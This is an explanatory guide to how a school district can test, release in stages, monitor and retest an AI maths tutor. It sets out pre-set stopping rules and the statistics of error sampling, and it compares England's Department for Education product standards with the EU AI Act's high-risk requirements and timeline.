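The district should choose its stopping rules before it sees any results from the release. Otherwise, staff who have spent months on the project may find reasons to excuse a bad week. The rules might look like this:

| Problem | What the district checks | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 100 replies a week, each from a different conversation | 10 or more are wrong, and a second sample has the same result |
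| Errors in one language | English and Spanish samples, counted separately | Either sample meets the rule above |
| Unsuitable replies | Teachers' verdicts on the same replies | Teachers would not have sent 30 or more |
| Serious harm | Every alert and complaint | One confirmed case |

Suppose that changes to the prompt have raised the tutor's accuracy on new questions to 95%, and the district will accept a 5% error rate. A weekly sample of 100 replies will contain five errors on average, but there is about a 3% chance that ten or more will be wrong in any given week, even if the tutor hasn't got worse. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 25%.

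The second sample largely solves this problem. A tutor with a 5% error rate has less than a 1% chance of failing both samples in any of the ten weeks. If the error rate had risen to 15%, the tutor would fail both about 89% of the time. While the district marks the second sample, teachers can approve every reply before pupils see it.

No statistical formula gives an acceptable error rate. A district might accept more errors in drafts that teachers check than in homework help that nobody checks.

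### Releasing the tutor under supervision

The district can give the tutor more independence in stages. At first, teachers answer pupils as usual while the tutor drafts replies that nobody sees until later. This can't harm pupils, but it tests only single replies, because pupils are responding to their teachers rather than to the tutor. Next, teachers see each draft and approve or change it. Finally, pupils receive replies directly and teachers check a random sample.

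Good results from the first month of teachers checking drafts may not last, because people change how they use advice as they get used to it. They may start to trust it too much, ignore its warnings, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

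For example, suppose 5% of the tutor's drafts are wrong. In the first week teachers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of the messages pupils receive are wrong. By the tenth week teachers catch only 40%, and the share of wrong messages has tripled to 3%, although the tutor hasn't changed. The district could detect this drop in teachers' accuracy by including a few drafts with known errors among those they review each week, and blocking any they approve so that pupils don't receive them.

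Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop at different times. For example, a district testing a tutoring tool could compare teachers who start using it in the tenth week with those who have used it all along, which would show the effect of getting used to it. Comparing teachers who have just lost access with those who never had it would show whether using the tool had changed how well they work without it. Wang and Baiocchi's mathematics covers tools that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, but they say the ideas also apply to language models.

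### Retesting after a change

The district should keep a set of marked questions that the supplier hasn't seen, and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the documents the tutor retrieves. It should also add recent questions, since pupils' requests may change as they learn what the tutor can do.

Testing both versions on the same questions makes it easier to detect a change. Suppose the old version gets 380 of 400 questions right and the new version gets 368, a drop of three percentage points. If each version had answered a different set of 400 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±3.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

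If both versions answer the same questions, the district can see that the new version got 16 questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrected only four of the old one's mistakes. The margin of error for the drop is about ±2.2 points, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. The supplier can also use the 16 new mistakes to see what to fix.

### England's product standards

British and European rules don't apply to an American district's purchase, but the district can borrow from them. For England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. It expects suppliers to:

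- state the age of the learners and the subject
- support claims about the product with robust and transparent evidence
- complete "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of potential users and uses
- test new versions and models before release
- make sure the product consistently performs as intended

Products for pupils should also give hints before full solutions. They should record prompts and replies so that the school can use pupils' real questions in later tests.

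The standards don't specify how many users or schools are enough for testing, or how accurate a tutor has to be. They mention multiple languages only in connection with blocking harmful content, so they don't specifically address, for example, a tutor that filters Spanish messages perfectly but explains fractions badly in Spanish.

The University of Oxford is developing an online resource with the Department for Education. Its *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that illustrate the standards. A school will still have to judge its own case. The department tells staff in *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) that "what is appropriate in one setting may not be in another".

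### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements for testing, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which educational uses this includes. A maths tutor could fall on either side of the line:

| Intended use of the tutor | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
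|---|---|
| Gives hints and feedback while pupils practise | No |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that teachers use when deciding grades | Yes |
| Advises teachers on whether to put a pupil in a beginner or advanced class | Yes |
| Helps pupils who choose to use it for informal learning, with no certificate | No |

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how much it could affect a pupil's education, not on how often it makes mistakes. A tutor that only gives feedback could have a high error rate and still fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* is a draft that was open for comment until 23 July 2026, so it may change.

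Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's rules for these systems. Several match steps in the district's procedure:

- Suppliers must test a system before selling it, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance.
- The test data must suit the people who will use the system and, where its purpose requires it, the particular place and circumstances.
- The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it.
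- The people overseeing the system must be able to override its output or stop it.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure. Two suppliers could also report different accuracy for the same tutor if one checked only the final answer and the other checked the working too.

These rules don't apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce them on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published on EUR-Lex, its legal website, moved the date for high-risk uses in education to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in preparing the technical standards that would help suppliers comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on how suppliers manage quality. The others are still in development.

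A system already on the market when the rules take effect can stay on sale without meeting them until its supplier significantly changes its design. The amending law's explanation of this exemption doesn't specify whether replacing the language model behind a tutor would count as such a change. A tutor on sale in 2028 may therefore not have passed the tests in the Act.

### What the buyer still has to do

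Neither set of rules specifies an acceptable level of accuracy or a minimum number of schools to test in. A supplier can't know every district's syllabus, or whether a particular teacher would send a particular reply. The district has to provide this information, even if the supplier has followed every rule.

The district can get some of the remaining information through its contract, which could require the supplier to publish results separately for each age group and language, name the model version behind each result, and give the district access to a sample of conversations. The contract could also require a month's notice before any change to the model or prompt, so the district has time to run its saved questions and go back to checking every reply if the results are worse.
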